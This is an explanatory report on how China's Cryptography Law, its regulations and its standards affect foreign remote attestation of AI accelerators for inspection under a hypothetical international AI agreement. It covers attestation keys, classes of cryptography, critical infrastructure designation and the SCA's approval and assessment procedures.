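# China's Cryptography Law and the use of foreign attestation keys and algorithms

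## Remote attestation and the Chinese rules on cryptography

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a device signs a report of its own hardware, firmware and software state so that a remote party can check it. Personal computers, cloud servers and some of the accelerator chips that train and run AI models use it. The chip's manufacturer normally creates the keys that let the remote party trust the signature, and the algorithms normally come from American or international standards. The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in force since 1 January 2020, and the rules beneath it determine which algorithms, keys and products an operator may use in each kind of facility. A scheme that works technically may therefore be unlawful in some facilities.

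Suppose China and several other states have agreed on limits to AI development, and a foreign inspector wants to know which firmware an AI accelerator in a Chinese data centre is running. Firmware is the low-level software that controls the chip, and it might count operations, log workloads or cap the speed of the links to other chips. If the operator can swap it unnoticed, the inspector can't trust any other figure the chip reports. The inspector is the verifier, the party that checks the attestation report.

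### The exchange between chip and inspector

The inspector starts by sending the chip a nonce, an unpredictable random number of perhaps 256 bits. Without it, the operator could record an accurate report in January, change the firmware, and replay the report in June.

The chip, for its part, has been measuring itself since it was switched on. A small piece of code, fixed in the silicon at the factory, runs first and computes a hash of the first piece of firmware before handing over control. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length. Changing one bit of the input changes the digest beyond recognition, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same digest. The first piece of firmware then hashes the next piece, and so on up the chain. The chip folds each result into a register R by the rule

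R(new) = H( R(old) ‖ H(component) )

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and on the order of loading. The fixed starting code is the root of trust: every later check depends on it, and nothing checks it. In an ordinary server the register sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an internationally standardised security chip. An accelerator may have a security processor of its own for the same job.

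Next the chip joins the nonce N to the register value R and signs the result with its attestation key (AK), giving the signature Sign(AK, N ‖ R). The chip uses this key only on reports it has assembled itself, so the operator cannot get it to sign a forged report.

The inspector now has a valid signature from an unknown key, which proves very little, since the operator could have generated the key on a laptop. The certificate chain connects that key to a genuine chip. Every security chip has a unique endorsement key (EK), normally created by the manufacturer. The manufacturer issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given model. The AK must also be tied to the EK. In some designs a device key signs the AK directly. In a TPM the EK usually only decrypts, so the certificate issuer sends an encrypted challenge that only the right chip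 can answer. The manufacturer's issuing key signs the EK's certificate, and the manufacturer's root key signs the issuing key's certificate. The inspector must already have the public half of that root key from a source they trust.

The inspector can now check the report by following the certificate chain up to the root, looking for revoked certificates, verifying the report's signature with the public half of the AK, confirming that the nonce is the one just sent, and comparing R with the reference value for the approved firmware. If only the last comparison fails, the chip is genuine but is not running the approved firmware. The inspector has no basis for trusting the report if the chain fails.

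A successful check identifies the firmware, but someone has to examine the firmware separately to establish that it is harmless. The check can also pass when it should fail, with no sign of the error, if an attacker has extracted the attestation key (AK) from the chip or if whoever holds the manufacturer's issuing key has certified a key that is not in any chip. A Chinese ministry may not want an American company to hold the issuing key, and a foreign inspector may object to a Chinese company holding it, so the two sides could disagree over the root key before any legal question arose.

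The exchange relies on three cryptographic parts, and a working system needs two more around it. Chinese law may treat each of the five differently:

1. **The hash** produces the measurement. International designs commonly use SHA-256 or SHA-384, and no secret key is involved.
2. **The report signature** comes from the AK, often with the elliptic-curve algorithm ECDSA. The private key stays inside the chip and therefore inside the Chinese building.
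3. **The device certificate chain** links the chip to the manufacturer's root. For a foreign chip, the private keys at the top are probably abroad.
4. **The firmware-signing key** decides what can run in the first place. The manufacturer signs each firmware release, and the chip refuses any release without a valid signature. This too is a vendor-held key, and the operator cannot replace it.
5. **The encrypted session** carries the report between chip and inspector, typically with the cipher AES. Of everything on this list, only the session conceals information.

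China has its own standard algorithms for hashing, signing and encrypting, called the SM algorithms. The legal question is therefore usually whether foreign algorithms may be used there for these functions, rather than whether the functions are available.

### Who makes the rules, and which of them bind

The State Cryptography Administration (SCA, 国家密码管理局), called OSCCA in older English texts, is the authority in charge of cryptography. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) dates the agency to 2005 and places it under both the General Office of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet. It is also the administrative office of the Party's leading group on cryptography. This double position has a basis in the Cryptography Law. Article 4 puts cryptography work under the Party's leadership and gives a central leading body the power to set national policy, while Article 5 leaves administration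 to the SCA and its local counterparts.

Party leadership affects how the SCA makes rules. Under an order on its own rule-making, the SCA must obtain the leading group's consent in advance when a rule touches on major matters, and the group's approval before publishing an important rule (SCA, 2021). An exception for foreign attestation keys in Chinese data centres would very likely meet at least one of these conditions, so a foreign negotiator who had persuaded the SCA's officials might still need the leading group's agreement.

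Chinese rules on cryptography come in six ranks, and a good deal of confusion in English-language commentary comes from treating them alike.

| Rank | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Binding, within the law |
| SCA rule (规章) | SCA, alone or with other ministries | Binding, within law and regulation |
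| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless another rule or an assessment relies on it |
| Cryptography industry standard (GM/T) | SCA | Voluntary, with the same exception |

The main regulation is the State Council's *商用密码管理条例* (2023), the Regulations on the Administration of Commercial Cryptography. "Commercial" cryptography is the class that protects everything except state secrets. A recent example of the third rank is the SCA's *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定* (2025), which governs commercial cryptography in critical information infrastructure, the networks that the authorities designate as vital. The SCA issued it jointly with the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, and it took effect on 1 August 2025.

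Under the SCA's 2021 order, its rules may not add to anyone's duties or reduce anyone's rights without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The SCA would therefore need such a basis to ban foreign attestation keys throughout China. However, the SCA interprets its own rules, and its interpretations have the same force as the rules, so it has considerable discretion where a basis already exists.

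Article 24 of the Cryptography Law requires companies in the cryptography business to meet mandatory national standards and any standards they have published for themselves, and encourages them to adopt recommended ones. GB/T and GM/T standards are recommended, so they are not formally binding, but in practice they often are. Fu, Zhou and Tan, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, give the clearest example in *企业数字化转型过程中涉及境外商用密码产品的合规之道*, an undated article on the compliant use of foreign cryptography products. They cite GB/T 39786-2021, a recommended standard that serves as the main yardstick in the cryptographic application assessment, which checks that a system uses cryptography compliantly, correctly and effectively. The standard calls for algorithms that follow Chinese national and industry standards. An operator who must pass the assessment is in effect bound by it.

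An industry standard can also become a national one. *政务信息系统密码应用与安全性评估工作指南* (2020), a guide for government information systems from the assessment committee of the Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research, is based mainly on the industry standard GM/T 0054-2018 and notes that a national version was about to appear. The published standards take precedence wherever the guide differs from them, so it ranks below all six rows of the table.

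### From a general ban to lists and assessments

The State Council first regulated commercial cryptography in October 1999, with Order No. 273. According to *People's Republic of China*, an entry in Koops's survey of cryptography laws (2013), people could use only products that the authorities had approved, and could neither distribute nor use products made abroad. Only foreign embassies and consulates were exempt from the approval requirement. Koops gives the title as "Commercial Use Password Management Regulations", because the Chinese word for cryptography, 密码, also means "password" in everyday speech. The 1999 regulations also treated commercial encryption as a state secret (Conventus Law, 2019). The 2019 law keeps that status only for the two classes of cryptography that protect state secrets.

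This regime covered the security chips that attestation needs. In *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China*, Li and Liu (2015), writing from the position of atsec China, an independent testing laboratory, counted 1,322 certified products, listed TPM chips among the types that needed a certificate, and stated that foreign encryption products could not lawfully be sold or used in China. According to the trade database of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, the SCA began classing TPMs as core encryption products in 2007, which barred foreign-owned firms from making or selling them. A foreign inspector's proposal in 2015 to rely on a foreign TPM in a Chinese server would have been quickly rejected.

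China removed the ban in stages. In September 2017 the State Council abolished four approvals, which Fu and colleagues list: for producers, for sellers, for foreign-invested companies using foreign cryptography products, and for foreign organisations and individuals using cryptography in China. That December the SCA (2017) repealed its three sets of rules on sale, on use and on use by foreigners. The same decision kept the requirements that the SCA approve every type and model of commercial cryptography product before anyone produced or sold it, and that the product use algorithms the SCA recognised.

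The 2019 law removed the rationale for requiring approval for everything. NPC Observer's legislative record, *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China*, shows that the SCA was the law's principal drafter, so the regulator was largely redesigning its own powers. The SCA's director, Li Zhaozong, told legislators in June 2019 that licensing every stage of commercial cryptography no longer suited the government's programme of administrative reform. He also said that the draft kept "appropriate" controls for certain products, for critical infrastructure and for purchases by state bodies. His speech is in the gazette edition of the law, the Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国密码法* (2019).

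The new law and the old regulations were then both in force for three and a half years, until the revised regulations took effect on 1 July 2023. The SCA's *商用密码产品质量检测机构资质认定服务指南*, a guide for laboratories that want to test cryptography products, cites both as its legal basis, including the 1999 article that required every commercial cryptography product to pass a test at a designated body. English-language descriptions of Chinese "encryption law" written before 2017 are therefore unreliable on what is allowed now, and those written before mid-2023 need to be read with care.

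### Why a signature counts as cryptography

It is hard to argue that attestation falls outside these rules, even though a chip that signs a report hides nothing. In Article 2, the National People's Congress defines cryptography as "technologies, products, and services utilized for encryption protection and security authentication" that transform information by specific methods. A digital signature is such a method, and its purpose is authentication. The English wording varies because 认证 can mean either authentication or certification. China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate Commercial Cryptography* (2023) translates the same Chinese phrase as "security certification".

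The Chinese definition is slightly ambiguous because only an enumeration comma separates "encryption protection" from "security authentication". A product probably needs to do only one of these to count as cryptography, though the pair could in theory be read as requiring both. Article 28 limits import licensing to commercial cryptography that has an encryption function, and that limit would be redundant if all cryptography encrypted. The older rules also support the first reading. *China Revises Rules on Commercial Encryption Products* (2017), by the law firm Covington, translates their definition with an "or" between encryption protection and security certification.

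All five parts of the accelerator's scheme therefore fall within the definition, or very probably do. The signature, the certificates and the encrypted session clearly do, as does firmware signing, which the chip uses to authenticate its firmware. The hash is slightly less obvious because a digest alone doesn't authenticate anyone, but here it feeds directly into a signature, and Li and Liu list the Chinese hash SM3 among the published commercial cryptography algorithms. The chip itself is a product, and running a certificate issuer or a verification server looks like a service. The State Council's regulations apply to activities within China, including the "application" of commercial cryptography. This covers an operator who runs the chip in China but, on the ordinary reading, not an inspector who checks the signature in Geneva.

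A better argument for the manufacturer relies on a letter that the Chinese authorities sent to American businesses in March 2000. The letter limited the 1999 regulations to hardware and software whose core function is encryption and decoding, which excluded mobile phones and browsers. An AI accelerator's core function is multiplying matrices, and its attestation circuit is incidental. The letter's continuing force is doubtful, however. Koops thought it seemed to cover only products from before 2000, although ECIPE treats it as a commitment to China's trading partners. When the SCA consulted on the revised regulations, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the definition to include the core-function test, but the State Council's 2023 definition does not include it. The argument may still help with particular lists of products, but it does not remove attestation from the law's scope.

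A product that falls under the definition does not necessarily need permission. Article 8 allows citizens and organisations to use commercial cryptography in accordance with law, and Fu and colleagues report that using a foreign product no longer requires any special approval or filing, with a few exceptions. The exceptions they discuss are critical information infrastructure and networks with higher grades under the multi-level protection scheme, China's five-level system for grading networks by security.

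## Core, ordinary and commercial cryptography, and which facilities fall under each

Article 6 divides cryptography into core (核心密码), ordinary (普通密码) and commercial (商用密码) classes. Articles 7 and 8 assign each class according to the information a system protects, regardless of who owns the system or how strong the algorithm is. Under Article 8, operators may use commercial cryptography only for information that is not a state secret. The same cluster of AI accelerators could therefore fall under any of the three classes, depending on the data its operator loads onto it.

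### Systems that hold state secrets

Core cryptography protects state secrets up to the highest grade (绝密级 in the gazette text), and ordinary cryptography protects them up to the middle grade (机密级). English sources translate the grades differently. The National People's Congress's official translation renders 机密级 as "secret" and ordinary cryptography as "common cryptography". The Diplomat (2019), a magazine on Asian affairs, calls the middle grade "highly secret" and uses "secret" for the lowest. A reader who applies the magazine's terms to the official translation could easily conclude that ordinary cryptography protects only the lowest grade.

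| Grade | Official translation | The Diplomat | Harm if disclosed | Class that may protect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 绝密 | top secret | top secret | extremely serious | core |
| 机密 | secret | highly secret | serious | core or ordinary |
| 秘密 | (not named in the law) | secret | harm | core or ordinary |

Article 14 requires core or ordinary cryptography when state secrets travel over wired or wireless links, and in any information system that stores or processes state secrets. Operators must use it for 加密保护、安全认证 (encryption protection, security authentication), the same two terms as in the law's definition of cryptography. The official translation of Article 14 joins them with "or" ("encrypted or authenticated"), which further supports the view that authentication alone is enough. An accelerator in a state-secret system would therefore very probably have to sign its attestation reports with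 core or ordinary cryptography.

The second part of Article 14 applies to the whole system and makes no exception for harmless information within it. An operator would therefore have a weak objection if it argued that the accelerator's firmware digest is not secret because the manufacturer may publish it. The same objection has some force for equipment outside the system, such as a power meter on the supply cable.

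Using core or ordinary cryptography rules out a foreign verifier almost by definition. Article 7 makes both state secrets, and because the law counts technologies, products and services as cryptography, the secrecy covers the algorithm and the device that runs it. Without the algorithm, the inspector cannot verify the report's signature. The inspector also needs the hash function H, which would be secret too, to compute the reference value for the approved firmware.

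China could give the inspector a sealed box that performs the check and shows the result. The inspector would then have to trust whoever built the box, because they could not tell whether it performed the check or always showed a pass. Giving the inspector the algorithm would be a leak, because Article 15 imposes strict confidentiality on every institution that produces, tests or uses core or ordinary cryptography. Article 34 lets the authorities recommend disciplinary action after a leak. Article 19 also lets the cryptography authorities ask the police and customs to exempt related items and staff from inspection, so a foreign inspector would be asking for access that Chinese customs officers may not have.

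Article 14 refers to systems, so it can apply to a hall that processes a ministry's classified files but not to a hall in the same building that serves commercial customers. If an operator loads classified data onto a cluster that inspectors have been checking, Article 14 applies to that cluster from then on. A government could use this to put accelerators beyond the inspectors' reach without breaking its own law, so negotiators would probably want advance notice of any such change.

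### Military systems

Article 43 leaves the cryptography rules for the People's Liberation Army and the People's Armed Police to the Central Military Commission, which commands both. The Commission must make them "in accordance with this Law", but the law sets no deadline and does not require the rules to be published. The Diplomat asked in 2019 how the military rules would differ from the civilian ones, which the law does not specify. Anything classified probably requires core or ordinary cryptography. It is not known which algorithms a military data centre may use for unclassified work.

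Article 43 covers the armed forces and does not mention their suppliers. A company that designs missiles therefore comes under the civilian rules, including Article 14 for its classified systems. It is unclear whether accelerators that a commercial data centre rents to the army fall under the army's "cryptography work" or the data centre's.

### Grades under the multi-level protection scheme

Every other system uses commercial cryptography. The rules for these systems depend on the network's grade under the multi-level protection scheme (MLPS), whether the authorities have designated it as critical information infrastructure (CII), and whether it serves the government. All three factors can apply to the same facility.

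The Ministry of Public Security described the grading procedure in its *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020), which Stanford University's DigiChina project translated into English. The operator first grades the network based on what it does, whom it serves, how widely, and what data it handles. From level two upwards, the operator files the grade with the police, who check it and issue a certificate if they find it reasonable. A new network must be graded at the design stage.

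Level three is the important threshold for attestation because the ministry has specific expectations about cryptographic products at that level and above. An "ordinary private network" usually means a company network at level one or two, and its operator has the general freedom of Article 8. A network's grade depends on its importance and the harm its destruction would cause. Operators propose their own grades, so similar clusters in different provinces may well end up with different ones.

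### Who designates critical information infrastructure

The Cybersecurity Law created the category of critical information infrastructure (CII), but companies could not tell who belonged to it. According to DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China's Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021), the question stayed open for five years. The State Council set out a procedure for identifying CII in regulations that took effect on 1 September 2021, which DigiChina translated as *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021).

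Article 2 of these regulations covers important networks and systems in public telecommunications and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services, e-government, and defence science, technology and industry. It also covers any other important system whose destruction, failure or data leak could gravely harm national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or the public interest. AI computing is not a listed sector, but this general clause is broad enough to include it.

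The ministry or regulator in charge of each sector writes its own identification rules and files them with the Ministry of Public Security. Article 9 gives it three main factors to consider:

1. how important the system is to the core business of the sector
2. how much harm would follow if the system were destroyed, stopped working or leaked data
3. how far the effects would spread to other sectors.

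The regulations contain no numerical threshold, whether in computing power, electricity or users. Each regulator applies its rules to the facilities in its sector and notifies the operators and the Ministry of Public Security of the result. Because the authorities of the sectors in Article 2 designate facilities, it is not obvious which authority decides when an AI facility is covered only by the general clause.

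The regulations don't provide for publishing the sector rules or the designations. National Law Review's *State Council Issues Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure* describes only a notice to each operator and a copy of the list for the Ministry of Public Security. When the regulations came out, Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that companies still had to wait to learn their category. The SCA's 2025 rules on cryptography in CII slightly widened circulation among officials by requiring each sector regulator to report every March to the SCA, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security on how its sector's CII uses commercial cryptography.

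A foreign inspector therefore cannot look up whether a given data centre is CII, but the operator knows. Article 30 of the 2021 regulations forbids the authorities and security contractors from disclosing what they learn while protecting CII, but none of the regulations' articles forbids an operator from revealing its own status. Other secrecy rules might forbid this, or the regulator might tell the operator not to. A declaration of status by the Chinese government, as part of an agreement, would be more reliable than guessing or asking the site manager.

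A facility's CII status can also change during the life of an agreement. Operators of existing CII must report major changes that could affect their designation, and the regulator then has three months to decide again. The operator of a facility that is not CII has no such duty, even if the facility has grown a great deal, but its regulator could still designate it.

Some government information systems are also CII, because e-government is one of the listed sectors. Article 24 of the SCA's 2025 rules requires those that are national government systems to also comply with the State Council's 2019 measures on government IT projects. Those measures presumably apply to national government systems outside CII too. Government systems that hold state secrets are outside the commercial class under Article 14 of the Cryptography Law.

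### Where large AI computing centres fall

No public rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to include AI computing centres as a group in CII or exclude them from it. The SCA's 2025 rules apply to whatever the authorities have designated as CII and do not mention AI.

Some official documents describe computing power in terms that could be mistaken for the legal term for CII, 关键信息基础设施. *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a report on AI computing services by 中国信息通信研究院, a state research institute for telecommunications, calls computing power 关键基础设施, "key infrastructure". This omits 信息, "information", from the legal term, and the institute has no power to designate CII. *江苏省数据基础设施发展报告（2025年）* (2026), published by 江苏省数据局, the data bureau of Jiangsu province, and others, quotes a Party plenum's call to build "new-type infrastructure", an investment-planning term, including a national computing network. Both documents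 suggest that officials regard computing power as important, which could influence a regulator applying the three factors, but neither changes the legal status of any data centre.

The MLPS grade is easier to estimate. In 2025, Beijing's municipal economy and information technology bureau proposed a local standard for new AI computing centres, *人工智能算力中心建设规范*, whose draft calls for the network as a whole to meet at least the level-three requirements. The Beijing branches of China's three big telecom operators and Alibaba Cloud were among the drafters, so the companies that build such centres evidently consider level three normal. The draft is limited evidence, because it is a recommended standard for one city and covers only new centres. Building a network to level-three requirements is also different from filing it with the police at level three. Still, an operator who built to level three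 and then proposed level two would need to explain the difference. The draft does not mention CII.

Among the likely candidates for CII, the **telecom operators** have the strongest connection to a listed sector. January 2025 guidelines on protecting customers' data, *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引*, also count model training and the scheduling of computing power for customers as internet data centre business, a category in China's catalogue of telecom services. A firm that rents out accelerators for training is therefore in the telecom business, whatever its main trade, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecoms, would probably decide on designation. Designation under the regulations applies to facilities and systems, so an operator's backbone network can be CII without its new AI cluster being CII too. The SCA's rules follow that designation.

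The most direct evidence on **cloud companies** is the Ministry of Public Security's 2020 opinions, which told regulators to include cloud platforms and big data platforms in CII where they meet the conditions for designation. China Briefing's *Critical Information Infrastructure in China* treats power grids, public transport and military suppliers as clear cases and large online services as less clear ones. The largest cloud platforms could therefore plausibly be CII, but public sources do not settle whether their AI clusters are part of the designated systems. The 2020 opinions also allow CII operators to move to the cloud, so a bank's designated system might run on a cloud company's accelerators, and the CII rules would then probably apply to that part of the cloud.

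The classification of **state-funded centres** depends more on their users than on their funding, which is not one of the three factors. A municipal centre that processes a city government's records is likely to count as a government information system, while one that rents capacity to start-ups resembles a commercial cloud. In Shanghai, the notice issuing 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智算中心建设导则（2025 年版）* (2025), the city's construction guidelines for AI computing centres, requires applicants to define a centre's function and users in their plans.

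Links between centres may strengthen the case for designation over time. A national action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to connect the leading providers' public computing resources by 2026 and to achieve basic nationwide interconnection by 2028. In 2026, two Shanghai authorities invited applications for nodes that would pool and allocate computing power for whole industries, under an existing national node. The more industries depend on a shared platform, the better it fits the third factor, effects on other sectors. This argument is stronger for the platforms that allocate computing power than for the individual data centres attached to them, because the network could route work around a single failed centre.

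**Private AI developers** that train models in their own buildings are the hardest group to classify, and perhaps the most important for an agreement on AI. They sell no computing power, so they don't clearly fall within the telecom sector under the guidelines on data centre business, although a chatbot with a mass audience might count as a public information service. Few other industries would stop if a developer's training cluster failed. But the second factor includes data leaks, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that the theft of a leading model's weights (its learned numbers) would gravely harm national security. A training cluster could become CII for that reason alone, and outsiders might never learn of it.

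In the table below, the entries for AI computing centres assume that they hold no state secrets and are not military systems.

| Facility | Class of cryptography | Rules that govern it |
|---|---|---|
| Military or armed police system | Probably core or ordinary for secrets; otherwise unknown | Central Military Commission's measures |
| Civilian system with state secrets | Core or ordinary | Article 14 and secrecy law, plus the CII rules if designated |
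| Government information system without state secrets | Commercial | Government IT rules and MLPS, plus the CII rules if designated |
| Designated CII without state secrets | Commercial | CII rules and MLPS |
| Other network at MLPS level three or above | Commercial | MLPS rules for the higher levels |
| Ordinary private network, MLPS level one or two | Commercial | General rules under Article 8 and basic MLPS rules |
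| Telecom operator's AI centre | Commercial | Probably MLPS level three; CII plausible, status not public |
| Cloud company's AI centre | Commercial | Probably MLPS level three; CII plausible for the largest platforms, status not public |
| State-funded AI centre | Commercial | Probably MLPS level three; government IT or CII rules depending on users and designation |
| Private developer's own AI centre | Commercial | Possibly MLPS level three; CII status unknown |

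## State approval of algorithms, protocols and key management in critical infrastructure

Among facilities without state secrets, designated critical information infrastructure (CII) faces the strictest rule. Its operators may use only algorithms, protocols and key management mechanisms that have passed a technical review by the SCA. An AI accelerator that signs its reports with ECDSA depends on a foreign signature algorithm, a foreign hash and keys that a manufacturer created. Whether an operator would break the rule by using one depends mainly on whether the rule covers cryptography inside a processor or only cryptography that the operator installs to protect its system.

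### How Article 27 became an approval rule

Article 27 of the Cryptography Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure (CII) to protect it with commercial cryptography where laws, administrative regulations or "relevant State provisions" require this. Those operators must also carry out the cryptographic application assessment themselves or hire a testing body to do it. The article does not mention the approval of algorithms.

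The State Council added the approval rule in its 2023 regulations. Under Article 9, the State Cryptography Administration (SCA) reviews and appraises the algorithms, protocols, key management mechanisms and other techniques used in networks that are legally required to use commercial cryptography. Article 38 requires operators of critical information infrastructure (CII) to write a cryptography plan, fund and staff it, and pass a cryptography security assessment before the facility opens. Article 39 requires the techniques used in CII to pass the SCA's appraisal, and the products and services to be tested and certified. Under Article 40, purchases that may affect national security also need a security review. Article 41 requires operators of all other networks to use commercial cryptography as the SCA prescribes for their grade under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme.

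Articles 38 and 39 repeat the qualification in Article 27, so an operator could argue that no law or State provision requires commercial cryptography in its particular facility. The SCA's 2025 rules on CII greatly weaken this argument, because they apply to all CII that the authorities have designated and their Article 9 states the approval rule without the qualification. Article 27 also accepts "relevant State provisions" as a source of the requirement, and rules that three national authorities issued jointly probably count as such a provision. This weakens any objection that the SCA may not create a duty without a basis in higher law.

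The SCA may appraise techniques for any network that must use commercial cryptography, but Article 39 makes a successful appraisal compulsory only in CII. A level-three AI centre that is not CII faces the question of foreign algorithms through the assessment instead.

### The 2024 draft and the final text

The clause on algorithms, protocols and key management has the same wording in the SCA's November 2024 draft and in the final rules. The SCA did not add an exception for cryptography built into processors, whether or not anyone asked for one during the consultation.

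The most relevant change is the removal of a sentence from Article 9 of the draft that required commercial cryptography services supplied to CII to meet requirements no lower than those of the infrastructure they served. That sentence could have covered a manufacturer that issues device certificates or runs a verification server for accelerators in Chinese CII, even if all its equipment was abroad. The removal helps the manufacturer somewhat, but only on the standards that apply to the systems behind the service, because the services that CII uses still need certification.

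The final text also requires operators to include their assessments in the report they send their sector regulator each January. After a serious incident involving cryptography, the regulator must now inform the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security as well as the SCA. A plan to commend model operators publicly was dropped.

In its explanatory note on the draft, the SCA said it was making the rules because some operators had piled up cryptography products mechanically or added them as patches, without analysing what their systems needed. It also said that a few (个别) networks and systems still used uncertified products or techniques that had not passed appraisal, which it called a considerable security risk.

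### What review and appraisal involves

Review and appraisal is an administrative licence for a technique, separate from the certificate for a product. The SCA describes the procedure in its guide for applicants, and sets four conditions:

1. The technique is one used by networks that must have commercial cryptography.
2. It is secure and suitable, represents an advanced direction of development, and is innovative compared with existing techniques of the same kind.
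3. It contains nobody else's intellectual property, or the applicant has acquired the rights lawfully.
4. It passes a technical evaluation and an expert review.

The application form needs a company's seal or an individual's signature, and the guide has no nationality requirement, so a foreign chip manufacturer could apply, on paper. It would have to submit a description of the technique, a self-assessment comparing it with Chinese and foreign equivalents, and a complete reference implementation with test cases. It would also need a written opinion on the technique's use from the operator of a network that must use commercial cryptography, so in practice a Chinese operator would have to support the application.

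Article 47 of the regulations forbids officials to demand source code from companies that make or sell commercial cryptography. The requirement to submit code is compatible with this ban if the application is voluntary and the reference code is written for that application. A manufacturer could perhaps submit an implementation of its attestation protocol without the production firmware, though the SCA's evaluators might want to know how closely the two match.

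The SCA decides within five working days whether to accept the application. A testing body then evaluates the technique, and at least three-quarters of an expert panel must support it. The SCA has 20 working days to decide, not counting the evaluation and expert review, so the whole process has no fixed time limit. The procedure is free. An approval expires after a set period unless the SCA renews it. The SCA can also limit an approval to certain uses, so it could approve a foreign attestation mechanism solely for inspections under an agreement, without opening CII to foreign algorithms in general.

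The innovation condition is a serious obstacle for established foreign algorithms. SHA-256 and AES would be hard to describe as innovative compared with existing techniques, because they have been American standards for over two decades and China has its own hash and cipher of similar strength. A new attestation protocol or key management mechanism would have a better chance, particularly if it solves a problem no Chinese standard addresses.

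Operators do not seem to need a new application for each facility to use the Chinese standard algorithms. *上海市重要网络和信息系统密码应用与安全性评估工作指南*, a guide by Shanghai's cryptography administration (2024), tells operators to follow national and industry cryptography standards, and to ask the SCA for a security review where no standard exists. On this reading, the review would not be open to an operator who wants to use ECDSA instead of the Chinese signature algorithm SM2, because a standard for signatures already exists.

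No public record shows that a foreign algorithm has passed appraisal. The SCA sends its decision to the applicant, and its guide does not provide for a published list, so an approval could exist without outsiders knowing. Indirect evidence suggests that approval is not routine. Fu and colleagues anonymously asked the cryptography authorities, the industry's standards committee and several testing and certification bodies about foreign products. They learned that a system without Chinese algorithms might fail certification or the assessment, depending on the technical evaluation and the experts' deliberations. If the common foreign algorithms had passed appraisal, the officials could have given a more reassuring answer.

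### The assessment before and during operation

The SCA tested the cryptographic application assessment in pilots from 2017, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The SCA's assessment measures have made it a general procedure since November 2023. They apply to every network that must use commercial cryptography, and Shanghai's guide counts CII, government systems and networks at MLPS level three or above among these. The 2025 rules repeat the three stages for CII:

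| Stage | Operator's duty | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Write a cryptography plan and have it assessed | The operator may not build from the plan |
| Before operation | Assess the finished system | The operator must modify the system and may not run it meanwhile |
| In operation | Assess the system at least once a year | The operator must modify the system and keep it secure meanwhile |

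Failing the check is far more disruptive before a facility opens than afterwards. A new AI centre that fails because of its foreign accelerators may have to stand idle until the operator fixes the problem, while a running centre can continue as the operator makes changes. Both the 2023 measures and the 2025 rules require yearly checks of facilities that were already running. An inspection agreement would therefore be easier to introduce in existing centres, at least at first.

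Adding attestation to a running centre could, however, send it back to the first stage, planning. The State Cryptography Administration's *Implementation guide for information system cryptography application* (2023) requires this when a change to major components or cryptography products may cause high-risk problems and the operator has to modify the plan. Installing a gateway through which foreign inspectors reach thousands of accelerators would probably count as such a change, but switching on a function that the accelerators already have might not.

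At the planning stage, the assessor considers whether the operator has chosen compliant techniques, products and services, whether the keys are secure, and whether the operator has good reasons for treating any requirement as inapplicable. At the second stage, the assessor uses the plan to decide what to examine in the finished system. How the operator covers the accelerators in the plan can therefore determine whether anyone examines their cryptography.

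Operators may assess their own systems if they have suitable staff, equipment and procedures. The head of cryptography or network security must sign the report, and the operator must file it with the authorities within 30 days. The operator must also keep the records for at least six years. The authorities check the filing for formal defects, and the SCA may review the substance of a sample. Local practice can be stricter. Shanghai's cryptography administration helps evaluate the plan for major projects, including any that cost 30 million yuan or more. That threshold would cover most large AI centres within the guide's scope.

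### What GB/T 39786 requires and how assessors score it

GB/T 39786-2021 sets general requirements, including the one on Chinese algorithms, that apply at every level, and technical and management requirements that become stricter from level one to level four. Operators normally use the network's MLPS grade as the level, and Shanghai's guide assumes level three for a system without a grade. The guide's template marks each requirement at level three as "shall" (应), "should" (宜) or "may" (可). The last column below adds the part of the attestation scheme that each item most nearly concerns.

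| Requirement | Level three | Part of the attestation scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the parties to a communication | shall | Report signature, certificate chain, session |
| Keep important data confidential in transit | shall | Session |
| Protect data in transit against alteration | should | Session, report signature |
| Secure the channel for remote management | shall | Session, if the inspector can also control the chip |
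| Authenticate outside devices that join the internal network | may | Inspector's own equipment |
| Protect important executable programs and verify their origin | should | Firmware signature, hash |

Protection of data in transit applies from level one, and authentication of outside devices applies from level three. At level four, the check on important executable programs becomes mandatory (a "shall"). This check is the closest item in the standard to attestation, because the accelerator's firmware is an executable program and the chip verifies where it came from.

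The State Cryptography Administration's *Testing and Evaluation Requirements for Information System Cryptography Application* (2021) lets the operator decide whether the assessor examines a "may" item. A "should" item can be left out if the approved plan explains which other measures control the risk, and the assessor then checks that those measures exist. If there is no approved plan, or the plan is unclear, the assessor includes every "should" item by default. An operator at level three could therefore keep firmware verification out of the assessment by describing other protection for its executables, but an operator at level four could not.

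For each item, the assessor asks three things about each object under test:

1. Do the algorithms and techniques comply?
2. Do the products, services and key management comply?
3. Is the protective mechanism in place, correct and effective?

The object conforms if all three answers are yes, fails if the third is no, and partially conforms otherwise. For example, an inspector's session that uses AES correctly but without a certified product partially conforms, because the mechanism works even though the first two answers are no. An item with several objects conforms only if they all do and fails only if they all fail. The assessor then looks at how the items affect one another, analyses the remaining risks and reaches a conclusion about the whole system.

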